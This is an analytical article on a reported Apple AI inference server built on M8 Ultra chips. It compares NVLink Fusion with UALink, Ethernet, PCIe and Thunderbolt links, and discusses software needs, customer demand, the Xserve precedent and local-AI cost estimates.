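In September 2026 Nvidia listed sixteen partners, including Arm, Intel, Samsung, and the chip-design software makers Synopsys and Cadence. Many of the partners supply designs, components or services to other chip companies. A listed company does not necessarily have a product with NVLink. Qualcomm, which joined at the launch with plans for a CPU, was not listed, although neither it nor Nvidia appears to have announced its departure.

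The table shows the companies with plans for a specific chip.

| Company | Chip | Planned system | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium4 accelerator | With Amazon's Graviton CPUs | 2027 |
| d-Matrix | Raptor accelerator | With Nvidia's Vera CPUs | Late 2027 |
| Rebellions | Rebel R200 accelerator | Alongside Nvidia GPU systems | 2028 |
| Fujitsu | Monaka-X CPU | With Nvidia GPUs in Japan's FugakuNEXT supercomputer | No date given |

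No system in the table is in service yet. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reported on 1 December that Trainium4 was ahead of its performance goals and still due to launch in 2027. d-Matrix (2026) expected to finish designing Raptor by the end of 2026 and to have the first systems ready in the fourth quarter of 2027.

Amazon's date may not apply to the NVLink version of Trainium4. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) reports that the first Trainium4 UltraServers, Amazon's own large AI systems, will enter service in the second half of 2027. But according to Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025), Trainium4 will use NVLink in MGX racks and the rival UALink in UltraServers. If Amazon has kept to that plan, the first Trainium4 systems could be UltraServers without NVLink.

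Rebellions and d-Matrix plan to split inference, with Nvidia GPUs processing the prompt and the startups' own accelerators generating the answer. These customers want their chips to work beside Nvidia's, whereas Amazon also wants racks filled with its own processors.

Nvidia often describes NVLink Fusion as proven, and the link, switches and rack have run at large scale with Nvidia's own GPUs. Nvidia had completed the design of the chiplet's first version by May 2025, but the chiplet has yet to enter service in another company's accelerator. If current schedules hold, customers will have one or two years of experience with it before 2029.

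## How the M8 Ultra could be connected, with NVLink or without it

No published account explains how NVLink would attach to an M8 Ultra. Apple's chip combines a CPU and a GPU that share memory, whereas Nvidia has one kind of connection for accelerators and recommends another for CPUs. The four designs below are inferences from the parts Nvidia sells and how Apple builds its current chips, and Apple may be considering something else.

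### An NVLink chiplet beside the GPU

Tom's Hardware suggests that Apple could treat the GPU part of an M8 Ultra as an accelerator and attach Nvidia's NVLink chiplet to it. This design closely matches the report because Apple would keep its own processor and memory. It would also use Nvidia's programme in the same way as Amazon's Trainium4.

One difficulty is that a UCIe interface for Nvidia's chiplet would need space at the edge of Apple's GPU die. Fast signals have to leave a chip at its edge, according to Doubleword's *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that*, so the length of the edge limits how many fast connections a die can have. Even the largest die that manufacturers can make, about 26 by 33 millimetres, has only about 120 millimetres of edge. On Apple's GPU die, connections to the CPU die, to the other half of the Ultra and probably to the memory already compete for that space.

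Apple would also have to add circuits that translate the GPU's memory requests into Nvidia's message format. The package would have to be larger to hold the chiplet and carry its signals to the circuit board. If the M8 Ultra has two GPU dies, like the M5 Ultra, Apple could give each die its own chiplet or have both share one, in which case half the traffic would cross UltraFusion. Apple would also need a driver for the link and software that lets a program on one GPU use memory attached to another.

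The interface could also affect Apple's laptops, because Apple sells the M5 Max, the building block of the M5 Ultra, in the MacBook Pro. If it did the same with the M8, every M8 Max laptop would contain an unused NVLink interface, unless Apple made a different GPU die for the server. Even then, Apple could keep the same CPU die, which would make a server version cheaper than a completely new processor.

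### NVLink-C2C between whole chips

NVLink-C2C would connect whole processors instead of only their GPUs. Because it is coherent, two M8 Ultras could share one pool of memory. Software might then treat a two-chip server as one large Mac. The operating system would still have to keep each job close to its data, because each chip would reach the other's memory more slowly than its own. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, C2C provides 1.8 TB/s between a CPU and its two GPUs, compared with 4.4 TB/s for UltraFusion in the M5 Ultra.

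This design would require deeper changes to the chip. Nvidia supplies C2C as a circuit design that goes inside the customer's die, so Apple would need a version for the 1.4-nanometre process reported for the M8. Apple's system for keeping memory consistent would also have to work with Nvidia's. Arm announced in November 2025 that its Neoverse server processors could join NVLink Fusion "with full coherency". Apple's CPUs run Arm instructions, but Apple designs the cores and the connections between them, so it could not simply reuse Arm's work.

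Four chips would be harder to connect than two, because C2C joins only a pair of chips, according to XPU.pub's *Nvidia Offers NVLink a la Carte*. Each chip would need three C2C connections to link directly to the other three. Otherwise some chips would have to relay data for others.

Nvidia's terms might not allow this use. Its product page describes C2C as a way to connect Nvidia's own CPUs or GPUs to custom chips. Its August 2026 post also includes links between custom accelerators and other companies' CPUs, which would not need an Nvidia processor at either end, but it does not mention linking identical processors from one customer.

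### A separate accelerator with its own memory

Tom's Hardware also says Apple might mount the GPU and Neural Engine die separately and give it its own memory, though it says there is no evidence for this. This design also fits badly with reports that describe the server's processors as M8 Ultras.

The attraction of such an accelerator would be faster memory. Eight HBM4 stacks at about 2 TB/s each would give it about 16 TB/s, more than thirteen times the M5 Ultra's memory bandwidth. Apple could also use NVHBM, the custom memory that Nvidia has added to NVLink Fusion, but it would depend on Nvidia for the memory design as well as the link.

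Apple would have to redesign the die's memory connections, develop a new package and add a CPU to control the accelerator. It would also give up much of what makes its chips unusual, because each chip would probably have less memory with HBM, and the CPU and GPU would no longer share one pool of memory. Apple designed MLX so that the CPU and GPU can work on the same data without copying it. A separate accelerator would have to copy data into its own memory first, so Apple would need to change MLX and its GPU drivers.

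### A full Nvidia-style rack

Apple could also build its chips into Nvidia's MGX rack and use Nvidia's equipment to connect the racks. d-Matrix plans to do this with its Raptor accelerator, using NVLink along with Nvidia's Vera CPUs, ConnectX-9 network cards, BlueField-4 processors and Spectrum-X Ethernet. Apple would not need the Vera CPUs, because each M8 Ultra has its own CPU.

Nvidia's Blackwell rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four. Apple's four-chip server could similarly be a single tray, which customers might buy alone or as part of a rack, though no report describes it that way. That would explain why The Information's sources were concerned about large deployments, which matter little for a machine that works alone. With 512 GB per chip, a rack of 72 would have about 37 TB of memory.

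The M8 Ultra would need the same NVLink interface as in the chiplet design, and Apple would have to change more of the surrounding machine. Nvidia's reference trays use only liquid cooling. Apple would also need drivers for Nvidia's network cards and a way for its operating system to work with the rack's management software.

### How well NVLink fits the chip

Two or four chips can connect directly, so a small server would not need a switch. With sixth-generation NVLink, two chips could exchange data at the full 1,800 GB/s in each direction, and four could exchange it at 600 GB/s between any pair.

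Apple could also use a single switch chip instead of a whole rack of switches. One fifth-generation NVLink switch chip has exactly enough ports for four accelerators, though Nvidia has not advertised an NVLink Fusion system that small.

The M5 Ultra's memory could not keep such a fast link busy. MacRumors' *Apple Debuts M5 Ultra* (2026) gives its bandwidth as 1.2 TB/s, which is less than the link can carry in one direction, even by Nvidia's newer, lower figure. A chip that receives data while sending also has to write it to the same memory, so if it sent and received equally, the memory could support only about 0.6 TB/s each way. Short bursts could go faster if the data were still in the chip's cache, a small and much faster store.

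A faster M8 Ultra might not solve this problem. If its memory reached 2.7 TB/s, as recent trends suggest, it could support 1.35 TB/s each way, half of what Nvidia plans for its seventh-generation chiplet. Unless Nvidia sold it a smaller version, Apple would be paying for bandwidth it could not use.

A four-chip server may not need that much bandwidth. In the earlier example of an 8,192-token prompt and an 80-layer model, each chip sends 32 GB, and four M5 Ultras need about 2.5 seconds for the arithmetic. To keep the exchanges to a tenth of that time, each chip would have to send data at about 130 GB/s. If an M8 Ultra calculated four times as fast, it would need about 515 GB/s. At that speed, if the server were answering 256 people at once, the exchanges would take only 2 milliseconds per token.

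By this estimate, about 500 GB/s in each direction would be enough for most of a four-chip server's work, and sixth-generation NVLink provides more than three times that. NVLink's low latency would probably be more useful to Apple than its full bandwidth, especially when the server serves one user at a time.

### What the software would need

Most programs written for MLX could stay the same, because they do not control the link themselves. A program calls an MLX function to add up the results from all the chips, and a part of MLX called a backend carries out the exchange. MLX's *Distributed Communication* lists four backends: JACCL, the older ring method, a long-established scientific-computing library called MPI, and Nvidia's NCCL, the recommended choice for systems that run CUDA. A programmer can switch between them with one setting.

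MLX can already use NCCL, but only on Nvidia GPUs. The parts of NCCL that move and add data are programs for those GPUs, and Apple GPUs cannot run them. NCCL is open source, so Apple could rewrite those parts for its own GPUs and keep the code that plans routes between chips. Or it could write a new backend for NVLink that does not use NCCL.

Extending JACCL may be harder than it looks. JACCL only sends and receives messages, whereas NVLink gives a GPU direct access to another chip's memory. To match that, Apple would have to let its GPUs address other chips' memory and signal one another when new data is ready.

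Apple would also want to take the CPU out of the exchange. If MLX's present handover between GPU and CPU took 10 microseconds, 160 exchanges would add 1.6 milliseconds to each token, however fast the link was. A new backend that kept this handover would lose much of the benefit of NVLink's low latency.

Ethernet would suit Apple's existing software better. Apple says RDMA over Thunderbolt uses an interface compatible with Verbs, which network cards with RDMA also commonly use. Apple would need drivers for the cards, but it could probably adapt JACCL without redesigning it.

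The quality of MLX may be a larger problem than any one backend. iLounge's *Apple Eyeing a Return to the Server Market* reports that MLX needs more investment and that AI developers need better support from Apple. A fast link would not help customers much if the models they wanted ran poorly in MLX.

### UALink

Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink) is an open standard for connecting accelerators. Like NVLink, it lets one accelerator read and write another's memory directly. AMD, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others announced it in May 2024. The UALink Consortium (2025) published version 1.0 the following April, which supports links for up to 1,024 accelerators.

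Each UALink lane carries 200 gigabits per second (25 GB/s) in each direction. About 20 lanes would provide the 500 GB/s estimated above, and 72 would match sixth-generation NVLink. UALink is therefore fast enough in theory, but its lanes would have to share the same limited space at the edge of the chip.

UALink 2.0, which Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance* (2026) covered in April, added two features that would matter to Apple. UALink switches can now do some of the arithmetic in an all-reduce, as Nvidia's can. The UALink Consortium's *Specifications* also describe how to build UALink into a chiplet that connects through UCIe, so Apple could buy or design a UALink chiplet and use it in place of Nvidia's.

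The UALink consortium released version 2.0 of its specification well before any hardware for version 1.0 had reached the market, according to *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects*. In early December 2026, Marvell cancelled its UALink switches because its main customers had chosen Ethernet. Tom's Hardware's *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (2026) quotes Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, as saying that "there is no longer a market for dedicated UAL switches". MarketBeat's *What Marvell Technology (MRVL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* adds that Marvell has moved its UALink engineers to Ethernet.

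Marvell also sells Ethernet switches, so Murphy has a reason to promote them. But the company gave up a product it had been developing, which makes the change in demand more believable. The change matters beyond Marvell's own switches because Marvell designs accelerators for other companies and supplies those companies with ways to connect the chips.

Tom's Hardware says this leaves Astera Labs as the only prominent independent company making native UALink switches. The startup Upscale AI also planned a UALink switch chip, SkyHammer. ServerNews' *Upscale AI привлёк $200 млн для запуска ИИ-интерконнекта и коммутатора SkyHammer* says the chip is meant to work with both UALink and Ethernet, with samples planned for late 2026 and volume shipments for 2027.

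UALink could remain in use as a set of messages sent over Ethernet equipment. AMD showed its MI455X platform with this combination in mid-2026, and Marvell will continue to support it. A dedicated UALink switch can have lower latency, but many more companies offer Ethernet switches. The shortage of UALink switches would matter less if Apple could connect its four chips directly to one another, although the UALink consortium describes the link as connecting accelerators to switches.

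### Ethernet adapted for scale-up

Ordinary Ethernet has two weaknesses as a scale-up link. A busy switch can drop data, which the sender must then detect and resend. Each packet also carries addressing information that a small group of chips does not need. This extra information is a significant overhead when one chip reads a few dozen bytes from another's memory, though it hardly matters for a 16-kilobyte message.

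In October 2025 the Open Compute Project started Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN) to deal with these problems. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies involved, according to TechRadar's *Meta joins Nvidia, OpenAI, and AMD to launch Ethernet for Scale Up*. ESUN covers how switches handle packets, errors and congestion. It does not specify how one accelerator accesses another's memory, so Apple would have to add UALink's messages, Broadcom's system or a system of its own.

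The chip-software company Synopsys began licensing one such design in 2026. When a packet arrives damaged, the link resends it immediately instead of waiting for software at the far end to find the error. The sender transmits only when the receiver has room, so a full switch does not have to drop data. EE World's *ESUN IP supports 1.6T AI networking* lists a 4-byte header and a speed of 1.6 terabits per second, or 200 GB/s in each direction. Three of these ports on each chip would provide 600 GB/s, enough for the four-chip server in the example.

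The ESUN standard is still being developed. The Open Compute Project's *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI* (2026) reported in April that the project had approved a document on what network operators require from ESUN. Equipment makers are moving ahead before the standard is finished. Arista Networks' *Arista Announces Rack-Scale Architectures for Scale-Up and Scale-Out AI Fabrics* describes racks in which up to 144 accelerators can reach one another through a single switch. One of Arista's partners, d-Matrix, has also adopted NVLink Fusion.

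ESUN is designed to improve on ordinary Ethernet, so Nvidia's claim that NVLink has much lower latency than off-the-shelf Ethernet does not show whether NVLink is much better than ESUN. Apple may also have experience to draw on, because Broadcom, its reported networking partner for Baltra, is a leading supporter of scale-up Ethernet. However, MacRumors did not specify which technology Broadcom was supplying.

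### PCI Express

PCI Express (PCIe) would probably require the least new technology, because it is already standard inside computers. PCIe 6.0 carries about 8 GB/s per lane in each direction, so a 16-lane connection carries 128 GB/s. In a group of four chips, a chip with a 16-lane connection to each of the other three could send 384 GB/s in total. That would be ample for the four M5 Ultras in the example but somewhat low for chips four times as fast. PCIe 7.0 doubles the speed of each lane.

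PCIe can also connect larger groups. Tom's Hardware's *Astera Labs showcases 320-lane PCIe 6.0 switch for vendor-agnostic scaling* (2026) describes a switch for up to 80 accelerators, due to enter volume production in the second half of 2026. Processors can read and write memory directly through the switch, and it can help with all-reduces. With 80 accelerators, each gets only four lanes, or 32 GB/s. Tom's Hardware says the switch has less bandwidth and higher latency than Nvidia's NVLink rack.

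Arvind Srikumar of Upscale AI, which is developing a competing kind of switch, accepts that PCIe works well in small systems where the processors and GPUs sit close together in one server and have fairly low memory bandwidth. An M8 Ultra server could fit that description.

PCIe normally has one host processor that controls the devices connected to it, but every M8 Ultra could act as a host. Apple would still need bridge circuits that make part of one chip's memory visible to another. One leaker has speculated that Apple's current servers use PCIe to connect M2 Ultras. If so, Apple's engineers have already solved this problem and know how well the solution performs.

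### Extending Apple's own links

Apple could improve the Thunderbolt connections it uses between Macs today. An Ultra Mac Studio's six Thunderbolt 5 ports can together send 60 GB/s in theory, far less than the other options, but their latency may be lower than the earlier calculations assumed. In *macOS 26.2 adds Infiniband over Thunderbolt support*, forum member leman relays users' reports of 5 to 9 microseconds. If those reports are right, four directly connected M5 Ultras could generate up to about 115 to 124 tokens per second in the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, compared with 93 at the latency Huang and colleagues measured. Thunderbolt could therefore be nearly as good as NVLink for one user with short prompts.

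Alternatively, Apple could put more dies in each package, as it may be doing for the enlarged Baltra processors that MacRumors described. A package with two M8 Ultras could use UltraFusion throughout and keep a single pool of memory. But UltraFusion relies on a very large number of short connections that cannot run across a circuit board. The package would also be expensive and hard to cool and manufacture without faults, and a four-chip version would be harder still.

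Apple could also design a new link with fast serial connections like those in NVLink. Copper can carry 200 gigabits per second about a metre, according to Doubleword, so distance would not be a serious obstacle within one server. Apple would have to develop and test the link and write all its software, for a server that might sell in small numbers.

| Option | Bandwidth in one direction | Latency | Maturity in late 2026 | Openness and suppliers |
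|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink Fusion | 1,800 GB/s per chip, or 1,500 by Nvidia's newer figure | A third of ordinary Ethernet's, according to Nvidia | Proven with Nvidia GPUs; no custom accelerators in service | Proprietary; Nvidia makes the chiplet |
| Native UALink | 25 GB/s per lane | Low by design | Version 2.0 published; few switches | Open standard, but few switch makers |
| Scale-up Ethernet | 200 GB/s per 1.6-terabit port | Low by design, but probably above native UALink's | Early products; standard still developing | Open standard with many suppliers |
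| PCIe 6.0 | 128 GB/s per 16 lanes | Higher than NVLink's | Widely understood; large switches are new | Open standard with several suppliers |
| Thunderbolt 5 with RDMA | 10 GB/s per cable | 21.3 microseconds measured; users report 5 to 9 | On sale in Macs | Apple controls most of the software |
| Larger Ultra package | At least 2,200 GB/s between the M5 Ultra's halves | Probably the lowest | UltraFusion is proven; larger packages are only reported | Apple's own design |

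### Why a UALink board member might choose NVLink

Apple joined UALink's board in early 2025. In *Nvidia vs Apple and the world*, Williams quoted Becky Loop, Apple's director of platform architecture, as saying that the standard showed "great promise", and took this as a sign that Apple would use UALink in its Baltra server chip. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware found it strange that Apple would consider NVLink instead, since the site expected a good selection of standard UALink switches to be available by 2029.

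That expectation looks much weaker after Marvell's decision in December. Apple's reported interest in NVLink came before the cancellation, so the cancellation cannot have caused it, but Apple's engineers may have seen the same loss of interest among chip designers that Marvell later described. Board membership lets Apple influence the standard and follow its progress, but doesn't commit Apple to using the technology. Amazon, Intel, Marvell, Astera Labs and Synopsys have backed UALink while working with Nvidia on NVLink Fusion.

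Another possible explanation, which Tom's Hardware calls speculation, is that Apple wants a complete system more than NVLink itself. Nvidia argues that companies often underestimate the work of designing trays and racks, testing a network and managing suppliers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a solution, but the work is real. Apple already builds its own servers, so it needs less help with trays and manufacturing than a startup such as d-Matrix, but it has no publicly known experience of connecting dozens of its chips into one scale-up system.

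The argument for a complete system is therefore much stronger if Apple plans to sell racks. In a server that never has more than two or four chips, PCIe or Ethernet could provide most of the necessary bandwidth without tying Apple to Nvidia. A company that uses Nvidia's chiplet depends on Nvidia for its supply and for later versions. The investment writer enertuition (2025) argued that no accelerator designer would want to depend on Nvidia and predicted that large cloud companies would avoid NVLink Fusion. That prediction was wrong, since Amazon has adopted it.

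Apple could put off part of this decision by giving the M8 Ultra a UCIe interface, which both Nvidia's chiplet and UALink's chiplet specification use. But the two need different message circuits, and Apple would have to include one set or both before it finished designing the die. For a server due in 2029, that probably means choosing by 2027 or 2028.

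## Who would buy the server, and what Apple and Nvidia would gain or risk

The main evidence that customers would buy the M8 Ultra server is that AI companies have been buying Macs in large numbers. Mac revenue rose nearly 29% to $10.4 billion in the last quarter Apple reported before The Information's story. TradingPedia, relaying that story, attributes part of the growth to AI developers who bought more Mac minis and Mac Studios than Apple had expected. But much of this demand is for something very different from an inference server.

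### What AI companies use Macs for

The largest known buyer of Macs for AI work is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Purchases Tens of Thousands of Mac minis, Mac Studios* (2026) cites an August report by The Information that the company bought tens of thousands of the machines over a few months, for reinforcement learning and to train computer-use agents. Its competitor Anthropic has rented Mac minis through Amazon's cloud service, according to TechSpot.

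A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error, in roughly these steps:

1. The training software gives the agent a task on a Mac, such as copying a figure from a spreadsheet into an email.
2. The agent receives a picture of the screen and chooses an action. The Mac carries it out and returns a new picture.
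3. When the agent finishes or gives up, another program checks the result.
4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in successful attempts more likely, then resets the Mac for another attempt.

An agent needs many attempts to learn a task, so developers run the attempts on many machines at once. An agent learning to use Mac apps needs real Macs, because Apple licenses macOS only for its own computers. The licence has long allowed two extra copies of macOS on each Mac, in virtual machines. At three copies per Mac, a developer who wanted 1,000 agents to practise at the same time would need 334 Macs.

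The model that chooses the actions can run elsewhere, such as on Nvidia GPUs in a data centre. The Mac then only has to run ordinary apps and send screenshots, which a cheap Mac mini can do. The reports don't explain how OpenAI divides this work. OpenAI also bought Mac Studios, which are more powerful than the task seems to require, so it may run some models on the Macs.

An M8 Ultra server would be a poor replacement for these machines. It would put a lot of memory and computing power into one expensive computer, while this kind of training needs many separate copies of macOS. Under the current licence, a four-chip server that ran as a single computer could replace only one Mac mini. A faster link between its chips wouldn't help either, because the agents run independently.

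### Evidence of demand for inference

OpenAI's purchases also explain only a small part of the Mac's growth. Mac revenue rose 29% to $10.4 billion, an increase of about $2.3 billion in a year. If OpenAI bought 50,000 machines at an average of $2,000, it spent $100 million, or 4% of the increase. Even 90,000 machines at $5,499, the starting price of an M5 Ultra Mac Studio, would account for about a fifth of it.

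Sales stayed strong in the next quarter, which ended on 26 September. Mac revenue grew 24% to $10.8 billion, about $1.1 billion more than analysts expected, according to The Straits Times' *Apple sales meet estimates, though China is a weak spot* (2026). But Mynavi News' *Apple 7〜9月期は12％増収、iPhone・Macがけん引 年末商戦期の見通しは予想下回る* (2026) attributes the growth to two laptops, the MacBook Neo and the MacBook Pro. The M5 Ultra Mac Studio, Apple's best inference machine, had been on sale for only five days when the quarter ended, so these results are almost no evidence of demand for it.

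Apple's refusal to let other companies use Private Cloud Compute is more relevant, because those companies wanted to run models on Apple hardware, which the M8 Ultra server would let them do. But the reports don't give the number of companies that asked or how much they would have paid. Some may have wanted Apple to operate the servers for them, so a machine they had to install and maintain themselves would not suit them.

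Some organisations have good reasons to keep inference on their own equipment. In a separate article on Apple's business products, Mynavi News gives the example of Nabla, a medical AI company. Its voice-input software for the Mac, released in July 2026, processes speech on the computer, so patients' conversations never go to the cloud. The article also cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that half of companies' AI inference work will run on users' devices or nearby equipment by 2030. The forecast covers phones and laptops as well as servers, so it is not an estimate of how many companies would want a machine with two or four Ultra chips.

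Governments are the third group of intended customers. They have obvious reasons to run models on machines they control, but no report names a government that has asked Apple for the server.

### What Apple lacks as a supplier to businesses

The demand from AI companies caught Apple unprepared. According to TechRadar, Apple had no AI strategy for large businesses, no business engineering team and no developer-relations staff to handle these orders. Because of Mac shortages, many customers instead bought similar small computers, Nvidia's DGX Spark or AMD's Ryzen AI Halo.

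A company that buys a server for daily use expects more help than someone who buys a desktop computer. TechSpot lists installation help, developer tools, software support and long-term service commitments. If a server fails, a whole department may be unable to work, so the customer needs spare parts and an engineer quickly. Apple would have to build much of this support organisation before 2029, and the cost would not depend much on how many servers it sold.

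Apple has some of the necessary software. In April 2026 it launched Apple Business, a free service that lets companies manage their iPhones, iPads and Macs, install apps on them and control who signs in. Mynavi News points out that the service cannot distribute or update AI models, monitor a cluster or measure whether the AI is worth its cost. A customer with several Mac Studios has to find or write other software for those tasks. Mynavi News concludes that Apple offers good components for a company's AI system but not yet a complete system.

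Memory is another obstacle, and Apple can't solve it by hiring people. AI data centres have bought so much memory that supplies are short and prices have risen steeply. MacRumors' *Apple's Q4 2026 Earnings Call Takeaways* (2026) includes rising memory costs among the main subjects of Ternus's first earnings call as chief executive. In coverage collected by Tsai (2026) in *Apple's Q4 2026 Results*, Ternus calls the price increases "unprecedented" and Apple expects memory to cost even more in 2027. Apple expects to keep 45 to 46% of its revenue after production costs in the last quarter of 2026, down from 47.9% in the quarter before, though refunded tariffs had added about one percentage point to the earlier figure.

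A server with four 512 GB chips would contain 2 TB of memory, as much as 128 laptops with 16 GB each. With 1.5 TB per chip, the reported design target for the M7 Ultra, it would contain 6 TB, as much as 384 laptops. If memory were still scarce in 2029, Apple would have to earn more from each server than from the laptops it could make with the same memory to justify building it.

Nvidia would be competing for the same supply. By late October 2026, it had promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia said the increase came mainly from multi-year memory contracts. Only $26 billion of the total falls after January 2029, so these commitments would take up little of the supply when Apple's server might go on sale.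 But Nvidia will probably sign more contracts before then, and memory makers have good reason to favour a customer that commits so much money in advance.

### The Xserve

Apple has sold servers before. In 2002 it launched the Xserve, which was one rack unit (about 4.4 centimetres) high and ran the server version of the Mac operating system. The first models had PowerPC G4 processors, and later ones had Intel Xeons, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Máy chủ AI Apple lộ diện với chip M8 Ultra*. In November 2010 Apple gave customers less than three months' notice that it would stop selling the Xserve at the end of January 2011.

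Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, explained the decision in an email to a customer: "Hardly anyone was buying them." TechRadar reports that the research firm Gartner estimated sales at about 10,000 a quarter. At the last model's starting price of roughly $3,000, those sales would have brought in about $120 million a year. dientuungdung.vn blames Apple's lack of attention to business customers and limited support for them.

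That explanation applies to the new server, since The Information's sources describe the same weakness. Apple also gave little notice before discontinuing the Xserve, which may make some buyers cautious. A company that plans to use a server for five years needs to know that Apple will supply parts and updates for all five, and Apple has not set out a long-term plan for such products.

The new server would differ from the Xserve, which in its last years had the same Intel processors as servers from Dell, HP and others, so customers had little reason to choose it except for Apple's software. No other server maker would sell the M8 Ultra, and its large unified memory would give some customers a reason to buy it even if they didn't care about macOS. TechSpot also expects Apple to design the new machine for inference rather than general server work. That would reduce the number of possible customers,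 but Apple would need fewer of them because each server would cost far more. If Apple sold 40,000 a year, as it did with the Xserve, at an assumed price of $100,000 each, it would take in $4 billion a year.

When Apple discontinued the Xserve, it told customers to use Mac minis and Mac Pros instead, because these cheaper machines could do much of the same work. A cluster of Mac Studios could compete with an M8 Ultra server in the same way, so the Xserve's replacements may be a better warning than its sales.

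### What else a customer could buy

The M8 Ultra server has no price yet, but systems similar to its future competitors already exist. The table compares a four-Mac cluster with two small desktop systems and one of Nvidia's large racks.

| System | Memory for AI models | Total memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four M5 Ultra Mac Studios, 512 GB each | 2 TB | 4.8 TB/s | About $60,000, from Engadget's estimate |
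| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 0.27 TB/s | $3,999 at its launch in October 2025 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo, first version | 128 GB | 0.26 TB/s | – |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack | About 20 TB | 576 TB/s | $3.7 million to $4 million, estimated in 2025 |

The dash means no reliable current price is available. Memory has become much more expensive since the DGX Spark's launch, so the Spark's old price is probably lower than what a buyer would pay now. The rack's price, which is also old, comes from the investment firm Loop Capital, as reported in heise online's *Major server purchase*. The table leaves out the additional, slower memory attached to the rack's CPUs.

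At these prices, the Macs cost about $29 per gigabyte of memory and the rack about $186. Bandwidth is cheaper on the rack, at about $6,700 per terabyte per second compared with $12,500 on the Macs. Apple is therefore better value for holding a very large model, and Nvidia for producing as many tokens as possible. The rack also has far more arithmetic power, and its NVLink connections let it use its combined bandwidth much more effectively than a group of Macs can.

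The comparison changes for customers who don't need much memory. If the basic M5 Ultra Mac Studio has the full 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth, that bandwidth costs about $4,600 per TB/s, less than the rack's. The 512 GB version is no faster but costs nearly three times as much because of Apple's high prices for extra memory.

Sixteen DGX Sparks would be similar to the Mac cluster on paper, with 2 TB of memory and 4.4 TB/s of total bandwidth for about $64,000 at the launch price. But the software would have to divide a large model among sixteen machines instead of four, and the owner would need a network switch to connect them. For a model small enough to fit on one Spark, a customer might still prefer Nvidia because the Spark runs CUDA, which most AI developers already use.

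The Ryzen AI Halo is closer to a DGX Spark than to a Mac Studio in memory and bandwidth. Neither the Halo nor the Spark can hold even half of a trillion-parameter model by itself. They compete more with a Mac mini or a modest Mac Studio than with the planned server, but a developer who starts on one may later buy a larger machine that runs the same software. Apple's shortages have therefore cost it more than the immediate sales.

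The gap in this market is between $60,000 worth of Macs and a rack that costs millions. Other manufacturers already sell servers with eight Nvidia GPUs in that range, with the support that Apple lacks. To stand out, Apple's server would have to offer much more memory for the same money. It would also have to be noticeably better than four Mac Studios cabled together, or customers would buy the Macs. A faster link is one possible improvement, which may be why Apple is interested in NVLink even though other links could probably handle such a small machine. Remote management, spare power supplies and a case that fits a rack might persuade as many customers as a faster link would.

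### Apple's estimate of what local AI saves

Apple has published a case for running models locally. According to Mynavi News, Apple's example is a Mac Studio that runs an 80-billion-parameter model for 12 hours a day and produces about 300 million tokens a month. Apple estimates that the same work would cost one user $900 to $1,500 a month through a cloud provider's API. It says the Mac would pay for itself within months and that further use would then cost nothing.

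The calculation behind such a claim is:

**months to recover the price = purchase price ÷ (monthly cloud bill avoided − monthly running costs)**

Excluding running costs, a $5,499 Mac Studio would pay for itself in about four to six months, and the 512 GB version, at $15,000, in 10 to 17 months. Apple's arithmetic is therefore reasonable for the cheaper machine if a customer avoids a cloud bill of that size, but that depends on three assumptions.

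Apple assumes very heavy use of 300 million tokens a month, or 10 million a day, which is more than 7 million words. No one could read that much, so the figure makes sense only for AI agents that work for hours with little supervision, or for many people sharing the machine. Someone who used the Mac for one hour a day instead of twelve would save only $75 to $125 a month, and would take three and a half to six years to recover $5,499.

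The example also requires about 231 tokens per second throughout those 12 hours. An 80-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter occupies 40 GB. If it used every parameter for each token, an M5 Ultra could generate at most 30 tokens per second for one user. Apple must therefore be assuming a mixture-of-experts model with few active parameters, several requests at once, or a total that includes prompt tokens. The last possibility would matter a lot, because cloud providers usually charge much less for prompt tokens than for generated ones.

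Apple's estimate of the cloud bill implies a price of $3 to $5 per million tokens. The relevant comparison is with the cheapest cloud service that runs an equally good model. If that service charged $1 per million tokens, the monthly bill would be $300 and the Mac would take 18 months to pay for itself. The most advanced cloud models can cost more than Apple assumes, but an 80-billion-parameter model on a Mac often can't replace them. Mynavi News makes the same point and adds that the result depends on how much the customer compresses the model.

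Further use adds a little to the cost for electricity and much more for staff time. A Mac that drew 300 watts for 12 hours a day would use 108 kilowatt-hours a month, which would cost about $16 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An administrator who spent one day a month on the machine could easily cost more than a year's electricity.

The same formula shows how busy an M8 Ultra server would need to be to pay for itself. Suppose it cost $100,000, had no running costs and replaced a cloud service priced at $3 per million tokens. To recover its price in three years, it would have to produce about 926 million tokens a month, or 357 per second, day and night. At $1 per million, it would need to produce more than 1,000 per second. Four Ultra chips might reach that rate by serving many users at once, but few organisations would keep them that busy at night.

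Companies may still buy a local server they can afford, even if the cloud would be cheaper. Hospitals and law firms may not be allowed to send some documents to a cloud provider, and a factory or ship may have an unreliable connection. A fixed purchase is also easier to budget for than a cloud bill that grows as employees use AI more.

### What Nvidia would gain

Nvidia already makes a lot of money from connecting chips. Nvidia (2026) reported networking revenue of $14.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. This was about a fifth of its data-centre revenue, the same share that The Information gives. Nvidia then began dividing its data-centre results by type of customer instead, so this is the latest networking figure on the old basis. Data-centre revenue has since risen to $107.6 billion a quarter, according to Nvidia's November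 results. If networking is still a fifth of that, it brings in more than $21 billion a quarter.

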